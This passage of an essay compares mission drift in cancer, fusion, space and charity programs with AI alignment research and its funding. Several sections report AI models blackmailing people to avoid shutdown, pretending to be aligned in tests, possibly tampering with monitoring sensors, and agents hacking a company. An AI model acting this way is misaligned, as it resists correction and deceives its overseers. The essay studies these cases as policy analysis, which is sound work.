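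The awards take a small share of the budget, but if an ordinary project grant costs about $600,000 a year, the same money would fund roughly 1,000 of them, at a time when the cancer institute expects to turn down almost nine applications in ten. Whether the awards are worth the money depends on what the hubs deliver. After 20 years, their defenders can point to faster ethics reviews and well-trained people but to no estimate of treatments gained. Hak and colleagues' result is awkward for both the program's critics and its defenders. If the scientists who won the awards carried on much as before, the program neither drew them away from basic research nor brought them closer to patients.

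## How to tell drift from a justified change of direction

Many programs are harder to sort than the NIH's translational awards, because their leaders can offer good reasons for a change that also keeps them employed. Four questions help to separate drift from a justified change:

1. Did the program's leaders state the change and argue for it openly?
2. Did those to whom the program answers approve it?
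3. Is there still a checkable path from the new work to the mission?
4. Would anyone have chosen the new direction if jobs, careers and budgets had not depended on it?

### Why these four

When leaders argue openly for a change, they have to say what the program will give up, and opponents can respond. An announcement alone is not enough. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Drifting effectively* (2019), which summarises work by Grimes and colleagues, describes how organisations can present a change as building on their old purpose. Google entered robotics and biotechnology in a co-ordinated way, and the public saw these businesses as additions to a company that organises information. A research agency could present a change the same way without mentioning what it had stopped doing. The Department of Energy's 1996 fusion plan meets the standard of open argument because it listed the machines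 and projects the department was ending.

A program spends other people's money for a purpose they accepted, so its managers should not replace that purpose without approval, however frankly they explain themselves. Approval comes mainly from legislators for an agency and from donors and volunteers for a charity, where patients also have a claim even if they have no vote. An approved change can still be unwise. In The New Atlantis' *Must Science Be Useful?* (2017), a collection of letters, the policy analyst Brooke Struck warns that if the users of research dictated its agenda, they would only replace the scientists who dictate it now, and that what convinces people is not always true.

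A checkable path is a chain of steps from the work to the mission, at least one of which could be found false by a given date. The path must be checkable because an ingenious manager can connect almost any research to better health. The wheat breeders' chain would have failed as soon as somebody asked whether hungry households could buy the seed. Looking for a checkable path also reveals drift in programs that nobody decided to change.

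The question about jobs is the hardest to answer, since nobody can observe what people would have chosen in other circumstances. It still matters because the people who stand to lose their jobs usually supply most of the expert evidence, and they can be sincere and wrong. It helps to ask instead whether the change's supporters gave anything up by making it, and what an outsider would do with the same money and none of the staff. A self-interested change may still be a good one, so a bad answer is mainly a reason to examine the path more strictly.

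### The March of Dimes

President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. Millions of people funded it with small gifts through an appeal called the March of Dimes, whose name it later took. By 1954 it was collecting nearly half of all donations to American health charities, according to PBS, although several other diseases threatened more people. It paid for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine, and in April 1955 scientists announced that the vaccine was safe and effective. The foundation could then have closed, taken the fight against polio overseas or found another purpose.

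*Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) uses the foundation's archives to show how the foundation chose its new mission. In 1951, as Salk was starting on the vaccine, the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to the head of General Motors and said his car was "going to be declared obsolete". He asked a colleague, Melvin Glasser, to take charge of planning for the future. In 1954 Gallup polled 2,000 people for the foundation, and researchers at Columbia University interviewed 1,000 more, along with 234 leaders of local chapters. Glasser drew up 28 criteria and identified 16 neglected health problems. In November 1956 O'Connor and three advisers met in the Bahamas and settled on arthritis and birth defects.

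O'Connor announced the change openly in July 1958, at a press conference that radio, television and newsreels carried across the country. He had already told the press that the plans were "many years in the making", as Time's *Medicine* reported. But he was vague about what would change. He said the foundation would be a "flexible force" that could turn to any disease while keeping its old commitments. A Utah newspaper's report, *Show Tells Of New Fields For The National Foundation Work*, quotes a county chairman who had watched O'Connor on a closed-circuit broadcast. The chairman said O'Connor had made it very clear that caring for polio patients was "our primary responsibility". O'Connor ended that care in 1960, because chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million.

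Approval is more doubtful. The surveys suggested that the public and the volunteers would probably support a broader program, and few government agencies ask as carefully. But the volunteers heard about the plan only after the leaders had chosen it, and there is no sign that polio patients had any say. The sociologist David Sills offered evidence that the volunteers were ready for the change. In *The Volunteers* (1957), written before the announcement, he predicted that the foundation would adapt because its volunteers had already made it more than a campaign against one disease. He was not entirely independent, since Columbia's research bureau and Gallup supported his study, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, and both had advised the foundation. He was also too hopeful, because more volunteers left than headquarters had expected when it ended patient aid and merged chapters.

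In 1958 the March of Dimes had no aim that could be checked. No medical research could fall outside the work of a "flexible force", so no result could show that the foundation had gone wrong. Its aims became easier to check as it narrowed them. In 1964 it handed arthritis to a new charity, and from 1965 it concentrated on birth defects, which doctors can count. It later promoted vaccination against rubella, which can damage a fetus, and in 1998 it began a campaign to persuade women to take folic acid, a vitamin that prevents some defects of the brain and spine. In 2003 it promised to help cut the rate of premature births by at least 15% by 2010. The March of Dimes history, which its archivist wrote in 2010, acknowledges that public awareness rose but the rate kept climbing, so the foundation had clearly missed its target. Its chief medical officer told Associations Now (2020) that polio had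 been simpler, with one virus and one vaccine.

Jobs and budgets influenced the choice. One of Glasser's essential criteria was that the new problem should threaten people of every region and class, because the foundation depended on small gifts from all of them. Glasser considered the diseases of old age a huge public health concern, but O'Connor thought they wouldn't interest the chapters. An outsider would have accepted some of the other reasons. For instance, the foundation knew a great deal about viruses, and its medical director thought a virus might cause arthritis. O'Connor said it would be a "criminal disservice" to close an organisation with so much talent and experience, and he had a point, because its network of 3,100 chapters would have been expensive to rebuild. But the same argument would justify keeping almost any large organisation, and Congress used a version of it to preserve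 the Shuttle's workforce in 2010.

Later judges have disagreed about the result. In the Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal*, Joe Maciariello argues that the foundation should have celebrated its success and disbanded, and asks whether carrying on was a waste of society's resources. His evidence is that it became less visible and now receives only a tiny share of donations, which does not show whether babies are healthier. Sills made the opposite mistake of treating the foundation's success as a charity as evidence for the change. In a later encyclopedia article, *Voluntary Associations*, he wrote that events had borne out his prediction because the foundation was still a successful charity in 1967. He called the change a "succession of goals", the sociologist Peter Blau's term for an organisation adopting a new goal to justify its existence after reaching its old one. In the same article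 he classed the Young Men's Christian Association as a success because it grew after shifting its emphasis from evangelism to sport and social activities, though a donor who had paid for evangelism might have called that drift.

Neither man compared what the foundation achieved with what the same money could have done at a children's hospital or in vaccinating children against polio abroad. Without that comparison, it seems fairest to say that the foundation openly changed direction in 1958, but that the change became well justified only after 1965, when the foundation had a definite problem to work on.

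### Where the answers conflict

The same questions give mixed results for the government programs.

| Change | Openly argued? | Approved? | Checkable path to the mission? | Likely without jobs and budgets at stake? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion concentrates on the tokamak, to 1995 | Partly: budgets showed the cuts but not the trade-off | Partly: Congress paid, but had asked for more work on alternatives | To fusion power, yes; to affordable electricity, doubtful | Unclear: the promised date mattered more | Conflict; closer to drift |
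| Fusion becomes a science program, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Weak: no date for a power plant | Probably: it cost jobs | Conflict; reorientation with a poor path |
| Mouse tumours remain the test for cancer drugs | No | Nobody asked | Reasonable in the 1950s, poor by the 1990s | Doubtful | Drift by the 1990s; no conflict by then |
| Congress orders the Space Launch System, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Weak: the destination changed and the rocket stayed | No | Conflict; reorientation, probably for the wrong reasons |
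| ARPA gives up space work to NASA, around 1960 | Yes | Yes | Plausible, but hard to check | Yes: the agency lost work | Reorientation; slight conflict over the path |

The Space Launch System and the 1996 fusion plan were both open and approved, yet each offered a weak path to its mission. Self-interest explains much of the choice of rocket, but it can't explain the fusion plan, which eliminated many scientists' and engineers' jobs. People can therefore lose sight of a goal even when they aren't acting out of self-interest.

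For fusion before 1996, the answer to the question about the path depends on whether the goal was fusion power or electricity that companies would buy. In such cases it is fairest to use the goal the program stated when it asked for money. The fusion program's stated goal was a technically and economically credible source of electricity, which counts against the department. ARPA is hard to judge because its purpose was to prevent technological surprises, and surprises that didn't happen are hard to count. It cannot have given up space work to protect its budget, but like the foundation, it then took up new work when it might have closed.

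When the answers conflict, they should not all count equally, because they bear on different decisions. Openness and approval determine whether to call a change drift and show who is responsible for it, so a critic of the Space Launch System should complain to Congress more than to NASA. The path determines whether to keep funding the program. By the definition used for all these programs, a change that Congress has openly approved is not drift, but taxpayers may still be right to want it stopped.

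### Would these questions stop the best research?

Many scientists would object that undirected research often serves a mission best, so any test that demands a path to the mission will reject some of the most valuable work. In 1945, Vannevar Bush wrote that discoveries important to medicine had often come from "remote and unexpected sources" and would continue to. The physicist Michael Merrifield, in a letter to The New Atlantis, points out that Wi-Fi uses techniques that radio astronomers developed to process faint signals from space. He also repeats a remark by J. J. Thomson, a physicist of a century ago, that if government laboratories had existed in the Stone Age, they would have made wonderful stone axes and nobody would have discovered metals.

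Current critics of mission-led funding give a reason for this. In *Grand Challenges, Pasteur's Quadrant, and the Knowledge Problem*, Foss argues that the knowledge a funder would need to direct discovery doesn't exist until someone has made the discovery. A government can know that climate change is important without knowing which findings will help. Like Foray and colleagues, he thinks Apollo is a poor model for such problems. He follows the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who thought science advances because many researchers explore different problems on their own judgement.

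In *Mission-led funding is mission impossible* (April 2026), the biologist Austen Ganley applies the argument to New Zealand, where the government intends to organise research funding around four missions. Ganley gives the example of biologists who studied yeast and found molecular "brakes" that limit its growth. Human cells turned out to have the same brakes, which cancer cells escape. Yeast cannot get cancer, so a reviewer who had asked for a path from yeast to cancer would probably have turned the work down.

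Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argues against Bush in *Saving Science* (The New Atlantis, 2016). He calls the idea that progress comes from scientists following their curiosity a "beautiful lie". In his account, the Pentagon produced computers, jet aircraft and satellites by steering science towards its own problems. Early jet engines needed an overhaul about every hundred hours and burned far more fuel than piston engines, but the Air Force and Navy paid for decades of improvements because they wanted faster aircraft. He traces eleven of the thirteen technologies essential to the iPhone to military investment.

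Sarewitz's best medical example is a breast cancer program that Congress gave to the Army in 1992, with a budget of $210 million. Patients' advocates helped choose the projects. The program funded the studies that led to the drug Herceptin, after the NIH's reviewers had rejected the work several times. But it also shows the limits of steering. Fran Visco, the patient and lawyer who had campaigned for the money, concluded after 20 years that the program's main beneficiaries were scientists. Sarewitz thinks this happened because the Army could choose grants but could not co-ordinate the companies and doctors who had to turn results into treatments.

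Both sides argue from lists of successes. Foss complains that advocates of missions count only the winners and overlook the discoveries the same money might have produced elsewhere. He is right, but the examples on his side, yeast and Wi-Fi, are winners too. To settle the dispute, someone would have to compare how often each kind of funding succeeds, including the forgotten projects.

Some favourite examples of undirected research also had a goal. Another letter in The New Atlantis describes the discovery of rapamycin, a drug that prevents patients from rejecting transplanted organs. In the 1960s Canadian scientists collected soil on Easter Island to find out why the islanders did not get tetanus. A drug company looking for natural antimicrobials later received the samples, and Suren Sehgal, who worked there, found a compound in them that killed fungi but also suppressed the immune system.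 When the company was about to close its laboratory in 1983 and destroy the compound, he kept it in his freezer. Sehgal's story is a reason to let researchers with a practical goal follow up surprises, but it is weak evidence for having no goal.

Ganley gives a similar example from artificial intelligence. Researchers spent decades trying to make computers reason with symbols as people do, and later succeeded by letting them learn from vast amounts of data. Many of the researchers who tried learning from data also wanted to build intelligent machines, so the example mainly supports funding rival approaches to the same goal.

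The objection is strongest against anyone who requires every project to show a path to its goal. Suppose each undirected project has a 2% chance of leading to a treatment. A reviewer who judges them one by one will find no convincing path and reject them all. But a fund of 200 such projects has a 98% chance of producing at least one treatment, so the fund has a convincing path even though its individual projects don't. Its managers can say that they spend a fixed share on undirected work because a known share of past treatments came from such work, and others can check that claim. Ganley himself would split the system evenly between curiosity-driven and mission-driven research. He thinks missions suit the later stage, when scientists turn a discovery into a product.

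A funder that openly sets aside such a share is not drifting when it pays for yeast research. The questions apply to work that was approved for a stated purpose and then moved away from it. Applying them will still sometimes stop a project that would have succeeded. Herceptin shows that the usual alternative has the same fault, because scientists who choose their own subjects must still persuade a panel of their peers.

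### Judging after the result is known

A change of direction looks wiser once it has succeeded. In 1960, after the March of Dimes had changed direction, its chapters were in debt, volunteers were leaving and donations were falling. By 1970 the decision looked far-sighted. In its own history, the foundation now says that O'Connor announced a new mission of preventing birth defects in 1958, and it leaves out arthritis. The historian Gerl, who worked from the archives, says that executives redirected the foundation towards both. Leaving out arthritis, the part of the plan that failed, makes the choice look more deliberate than it was.

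The recovery was also only partial after inflation. Donations passed their 1954 peak of $64 million in the 1980s, and by about 2007 the foundation's yearly revenue was over $244 million. But prices had risen nearly eightfold since 1954, so the 2007 revenue was worth only about half the 1954 peak.

The success of a change of direction is some evidence of good judgement, though less than it seems. Suppose well-reasoned changes succeed 30% of the time and self-serving ones 15%, and the two are equally common. If a change succeeds, the chance that it was well reasoned rises from 50% to 67%. If it fails, the chance drops only to 45%. An observer who knows only the outcome should therefore hold a weak opinion about whether the change was well reasoned, especially if it failed.

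Hindsight can also make a reasonable choice look like drift. Testing cancer drugs on mice was sensible in the 1950s, so anyone who accuses later scientists of drift needs to identify when they knew better and continued anyway.

The best way to judge a change is by what people wrote before they knew how it would turn out. The foundation kept its surveys, so anyone can see what its leaders knew in 1956. There is no such record for the reliance on mice, because nobody ever decided to continue it. Weinberg was speaking from memory when he said in 2004 how long scientists had known about the models' weakness. Klausner's 1998 remark about curing mice is firmer evidence, because he made it while running the National Cancer Institute. The charge of drift is therefore better supported for the years after 1998 than for the 1980s.

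## Does the comparison with AI alignment research hold?

Alignment researchers argue in public, mostly on online forums, so outsiders can read what they believed before they knew how things would turn out. The best-known claim that their field has drifted comes from John Wentworth's December 2024 post, *The Field of AI Alignment*. He says that most AI safety researchers work on easy problems and neglect the ones that could decide whether humanity survives advanced AI.

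### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth doesn't try to prove that the field is searching under the streetlight. He takes that as given and sends doubters to earlier posts, including one by Nate Soares, who thinks an AI system's good behaviour is likely to break down when its abilities suddenly leap forward. Soares went through the main research proposals to explain why he thought they neglected this problem. Wentworth's own argument is about how a field could end up on easy problems:

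1. A researcher on an easy problem usually has something to show within months, while a researcher on a hard one often has nothing.
2. Funders can see results, but they can hardly measure how much the work improves humanity's chances.
3. People with results therefore feel encouraged and get more money, and people without them give up or lose their funding.
4. So the field fills with people working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter most.

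In his example, Alice spends a few months on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check. She correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to AI policy. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge them. He gets small but tangible results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him.

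The steps of Wentworth's argument are plausible, and something similar happened in biology, where ease of study predicted NIH spending on a gene better than its known links to disease did. But nobody has done a similar analysis of alignment research. The argument also cannot show that Bob's work is useless. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could be the right ones, so his conclusion depends on the technical dispute he set aside.

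Wentworth adds that some researchers turn away from hard problems before funders have any influence. Carol, another invented researcher, realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. She sees no way to begin on this problem, so she returns to something easier and justifies it afterwards, for example by saying that she is making useful progress at the margin. Wentworth admits that he is speculating about other people's thoughts. He also says that someone who avoids a hard problem can always find a justification. This makes this part of his account very hard to test, because a researcher with a good reason for choosing the easier problem would look just like Carol.

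Later reviewers of the post disagreed. One thought much of what Wentworth condemns is sensible prioritisation of solvable problems. The same reviewer cited the researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is bad, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. Another reviewer admired the description of Carol but thought researchers with good taste could also make progress by following their curiosity, much as Vannevar Bush's side argued in the 1940s.

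### Learning from the models that exist

The strongest reply to Wentworth is that work on current AI models lets researchers find out when they are wrong. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues this in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). His team's best measure is an automated audit. One AI model puts a second in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that the second could prevent by harming people, and a third judges how the second behaves. Scores improved markedly between the Claude models of May 2025 and those of November 2025. Early in 2025, Leike was worried enough about deceptive models to write an internal memo, but he says the memo did not age well.

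Leike's most specific example is a fault that led models to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic made training data aimed at the fault, and from September 2025 the rate of blackmail in tests fell to almost zero. Cancer researchers seldom made this kind of correction to their mouse tests. The evidence is measured, but Anthropic ran the tests itself, another AI model judged the results, and Leike calls the audit "very imperfect". A model may also behave better because it recognises a test, though Anthropic checked for this and concluded that it played a fairly small part.

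Leike accepts that his team is still working "on easy mode", since people can read and understand what the models do. Evan Hubinger, who leads another Anthropic team, makes the same point in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current models fairly well aligned, and the misaligned ones he has seen were easy to catch because they wrote down their bad intentions in their reasoning or misbehaved openly. He worries most about training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, such as running a business, because it would reward them for gathering money and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance of this causing a catastrophe at 20–25%, and almost two years later he thought researchers had barely encountered the problem. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly concludes that models are becoming better aligned,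 but not fast enough for the rising stakes.

The reply therefore answers Wentworth for today's models but not for later ones. Hubinger hopes to close the gap partly through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A more capable model may get better at acting well in a test without necessarily getting better at hiding what it is thinking. Wentworth is less hostile to interpretability than his post suggests. In the discussion that followed, he said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Others think interpretability is itself an example of the streetlight effect. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in one branch of it "misguided" and attributes the surge to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders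 and of grantmakers.

Hubinger's other method has a closer parallel in cancer research. Researchers build a known fault into an AI model, then test whether their methods can find and remove it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the fruit flies and other species that biologists study because they are convenient. The researchers know what the fault is, so they can measure how well their methods work. But as with tumours grafted into mice, the result matters only if the artificial fault resembles the real one. Hubinger wants to build faults as close as possible to the hard cases, but nobody can yet compare them with a fault that a more capable model has hidden well.

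### Which problems are central?

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* shows that specialists disagree about how much work remains. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. A month later David Dalrymple, who directs a research program at a British government agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. By contrast, *How hard a problem is alignment* offers a guess that the work is 10–20% done. Hubinger thinks the problem could well be as hard as the Apollo program, which his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty places above the steam engine and below a famous unsolved question in mathematics.

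This disagreement weakens the charge of drift. Leaf and Varmus disagreed about how to fight cancer, but both could look at the death rate. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure, so when Wentworth says a colleague has left the real problem, the colleague can reply that Wentworth has misidentified it, and neither can settle the dispute with evidence both accept.

The alignment community said it would advance alignment faster than AI capabilities. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that it did the opposite. His examples include WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. Some alignment researchers joined the project because they thought a model that could look things up might be more honest. According to Ngo, WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars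 into AI.

Many of these researchers also worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano, one of the method's pioneers, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. Ngo replies that people preferred the answers of a small OpenAI model trained this way to those of a model over 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. Another researcher thinks this comparison probably overstates the small model's advantage, because it was trained to please the same raters who judged it. Even if Ngo is right about the method, nobody knows how soon another company would have built a similar product. Ngo doesn't claim to know whether speeding up AI was bad for the world.

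Ngo's account is an insider's memory, supported by published papers. It fits the definition of drift better than Wentworth's does because it starts from a goal that the community stated. But part of the change happened openly. In its first paper, Anthropic announced that it was building a general language assistant to study alignment on it. The alignment community had no legislature or board that could approve or refuse such a change, so it is hard to say who would have had to authorise it.

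### What alignment shares with the older programs

Like cancer and fusion researchers, alignment researchers have a distant goal and rely on proxies in the meantime. Leike's audit scores have been useful, but they may not stay useful, since mouse tests in cancer research were also useful at first.

Reviewers of alignment research also come from the field, with even fewer outsiders than at the NIH. Transformer reports that many alignment researchers skip academic journals and publish on preprint servers or on LessWrong, an online forum. To join the forum's more selective offshoot, a writer has to win the trust of existing members. When the researcher David Krueger asked colleagues outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

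A few donors fund much of the alignment research done outside companies. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups concerned with advanced AI since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder.) The NIH's reviewers turned down Herceptin but the Army funded it, which shows why a second funder matters. An alignment researcher turned down by one major donor has fewer other funders to approach, and the next one may rely on the same advisers. The grant amounts are on record, but the evidence that the grants narrow the field's ideas comes from interviews.

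In replies to Ngo, a researcher at a small group called ACS described the downsides of resisting these pressures. In early 2023 the group saw several ways to make language models more capable, but chose not to write about them and worked on theory instead. It then had trouble keeping staff and finding funding. The researcher thinks the group would have grown and become better known if it had pursued those ideas. This is one group's experience, but it supports Wentworth's account of which work survives.

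### What differs

Much alignment research is done at companies that profit from the models being studied, which makes drift more likely. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". Wentworth imagines a chief executive choosing between two safety experts and adopting the views of the one whose theory is easier to reconcile with racing ahead. The evidence from AI is anecdotal, but Budish and colleagues measured a similar effect in cancer research, where private companies avoided long trials more than public funders did.

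Companies also have reason to fix faults that customers can see, and their researchers can study the newest models directly. This helps keep researchers honest about current products, but it does less to protect research on faults that customers have not encountered.

AI models change within months. On one difficult benchmark launched in April 2023, they at first did little better than guessing. They reached the level of human experts by January 2025, and the latest scored 90% or more by the end of that year, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that three months at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". The speed is well measured, but its effect on research is mostly a matter of opinion. Fast change should make a bad proxy easier to expose, because a method that worked on one model soon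 has to work on the next. The mouse graft, by contrast, lasted for decades. But fast change also makes tractability substitution more likely, because a researcher who spends three years on a hard problem may find that the models she started with are obsolete.

A short deadline can justify work on easier problems. In the invented example of two research projects, the harder project was worth 10 units to the mission on average and the easier one 1.6. If there is only a 10% chance that the harder project will finish before anyone needs it, its value falls to 1, and the easier project becomes the better choice. This reasoning also suits anyone who already prefers the easier project, so a belief in short deadlines probably makes drift more likely and harder to recognise. Nobody can measure how much time is left, and the evidence consists of forecasts.

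Because time is short, Leike proposes building an AI system that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. The system would then work out how to align its more capable successors. This is the field's version of the argument that easy problems supply tools for hard ones. Hubinger supports the plan but warns that people who have not worked on the hard problems themselves will be unable to judge whether the system is solving them. A reader of Leike's post objected that many copies of one model would make the same mistakes, with no independent group to catch them. Ngo expects such systems to speed up AI development more than their supporters think.

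Alignment failures may stay hidden. Operators can see when a fusion machine misses its target, and a useless cancer drug fails in a trial. But an AI model could behave well in every test because it has learned what the testers want, then behave differently later. In experiments, researchers have already caught models pretending to be aligned. The claim that more capable models will do so undetected still rests on argument.

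If it is right, researchers learn very little when a method passes a test. Suppose a training method has an even chance of still working on systems smarter than people. A method that will keep working passes today's tests 99% of the time, and one that will later fail passes them 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the method will keep working rises only from 50% to 52%. The hypothetical mouse test for cancer drugs was weak, but passing it still made a drug almost five times more likely to succeed in a trial.

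This difference makes drift more likely, and it could matter more than the others because it affects whether anyone can correct the field's mistakes. Garriga-Alonso expects AI to keep improving smoothly, with no single new model gaining a decisive advantage, so that people can fail many times and learn from it. On that view, alignment researchers who drift would still have time to change course. But if Soares is right about sudden leaps in ability, the first clear evidence of drift could be a failure that people cannot undo.

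## What alignment funders and laboratories could adopt

If a failure could become visible only when it is too late to correct, alignment funders need ways to notice drift earlier. The older programs suggest six: officials with real authority and fixed terms, stopping conditions written in advance, reviewers who don't depend on the field, money reserved for unpopular approaches, measures tested against the real goal, and promises that a program can keep without relying on others.

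Funders have reason to settle these matters soon because spending is growing fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Transformer's count of $205 million since January 2024 must have covered only part of these commitments. The British government has two smaller programs, the £59 million Safeguarded AI and the £27 million Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs.

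### Officers who can decide

ARPA-E's record supports giving one official the power to choose projects, since the projects that reviewers' rankings would have rejected did as well as the rest. The case for fixed terms is weaker because nobody has tested their effect separately.

Coefficient Giving has given its grantmakers authority similar to that of DARPA program managers. A typical grant now needs one signature besides that of the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the funder approved $10 million to help him start an institute. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post from its staff, estimates that a new grantmaker will direct more than $30 million in the first year. That is about what a DARPA manager oversees, judging by the agency's 2018 budget.

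Coefficient Giving treats long service as a strength, however, and the post cites more than a decade of watching which grants worked. The same staff also advise dozens of other funders, so their view of a rejected applicant may influence those funders' decisions too. Fixed terms would reduce that influence, but replacing staff would be difficult because the funder often hires fewer grantmakers than it planned. An easier option would be to limit the term of each program instead, closing every line of grants after perhaps four years unless somebody makes a new case for it.

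### Deciding when to stop

Authority also makes a programme easier to stop. Safeguarded AI is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. In 2025 ARIA was about to choose one organisation to receive £18 million for machine learning that would give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. The *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set a deadline of 1 October.

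David Dalrymple, who then directed the program, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why the agency abandoned the competition. Several new AI models in a row had exceeded his expectations, so he thought many of the capabilities he wanted to pay for would soon arrive anyway. He expected to reject every applicant, but he had not considered canceling the competition until a colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA moved the money to the program's mathematical tools.

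The agency later also dropped a second round of applied projects but let the existing ones finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), AI's rapid progress had disproved one of the program's hypotheses, that developers might not make high-risk models openly available.

This was a reorientation, because ARIA published the changes and its reasons. Few funders in the older programs stopped work because an assumption had failed. But ARIA had not written down in advance what would make it stop the competition, and the decision depended on a chance remark. The new direction also needs watching, because the program now concentrates on cybersecurity, which bears less directly on whether AI systems that do research pursue what their developers intend. Secure software is still valuable, and Dalrymple favoured cybersecurity partly because results come faster there. He also argues that the tools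 will help people oversee those AI systems.

Written conditions have a mixed record. ARPA-E's directors changed milestones far more often than they ended projects, and an early milestone can rule out a slow idea that would have worked. Alignment funders vary widely in their use of conditions. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new non-profit that works largely on theory. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The announcement mentions no condition tied to research results. By contrast, the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund gives projects up to £200,000 and, according to UK AISI's *Grants*, normally pays each month in arrears, after a milestone report.

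A funder can write down what would change its mind without setting monthly milestones, which would suit Resolution badly because nobody can schedule a proof. A grant of $160 million justifies the effort of writing this down more than one of £200,000.

Laboratories have written stopping conditions for themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if responsible developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy adds regular public roadmaps and risk reports. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary,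 reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

Anthropic changed the policy openly and argued, reasonably, that one company's pause may achieve little if its rivals continue. But the company removed the condition as competition made it harder to keep. A DARPA team cannot cancel its own milestone, because its program manager enforces it. A laboratory's promise to pause needs a similar outside enforcer, such as a law or an agreement among competitors.

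### Reviewers from outside

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Unlike the pledge to pause, this commitment puts a company at little disadvantage to its rivals, and the evaluators can say publicly if the company shuts them out.

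The older programs suggest that outsiders diagnose problems well but change little unless a decision has to wait for their findings. In 2011, independent cost estimates changed the planetary scientists' plans because their committee had the estimates before it made its recommendations. In 1990, Augustine's committee recommended phasing out the Space Shuttle, but NASA flew it for two more decades. Evaluators who could watch a model's training but not delay its release would be in the same position as Augustine's committee.

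Coefficient Giving has funded several of the best-known evaluation groups, including METR and Apollo Research. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Funding from the laboratories would be worse, but these evaluators share a main funder with much of the field, and they are unlikely to tell that funder that the whole field is working on the wrong problem.

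The Alignment Project shows how hard it is to find anyone without ties. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the project's £27 million, though the company says the money does not influence which projects are funded (Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board (Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*), and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, is one of the first 60 grantees. Expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the proposals, so he may have had no part in choosing LawZero, but UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* does not explain how the institute handled his ties to both.

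A funder could add a statistician from drug trials or an aviation accident investigator to its panel. This person would need time to learn the subject and would miss some technical errors, but could still ask whether a test predicts anything. Nobody had the job of asking that about tests of cancer drugs in mice.

### Keeping unpopular approaches alive

Fusion's history is good evidence that narrowing too early does damage, though it doesn't show how much a funder should reserve for alternatives. Resolution thinks safety research at AI companies has already "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. Its launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, proposes several theoretical approaches, led by research directors with substantial freedom to choose what they study and whom they hire.

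Coefficient Giving therefore put its largest AI safety grant into work that it could not expect the companies to do. But it gave one organisation, Resolution, almost five times the Alignment Project's entire budget, and Resolution's directors all report to one person, Geoffrey Irving. Resolution argues that ideas from different approaches mix faster within one organisation, and that a large organisation can better afford the security needed to use the newest models. It concedes that it may draw experienced researchers away from other groups.

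Some of Resolution's founders came from the team that ran the Alignment Project. UK AISI had promised to open a second round in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now tells applicants that a similar program is unlikely this year, without giving a reason. The founders' departures may have contributed. Researchers who had planned around the second round lost a source of money for unusual ideas.

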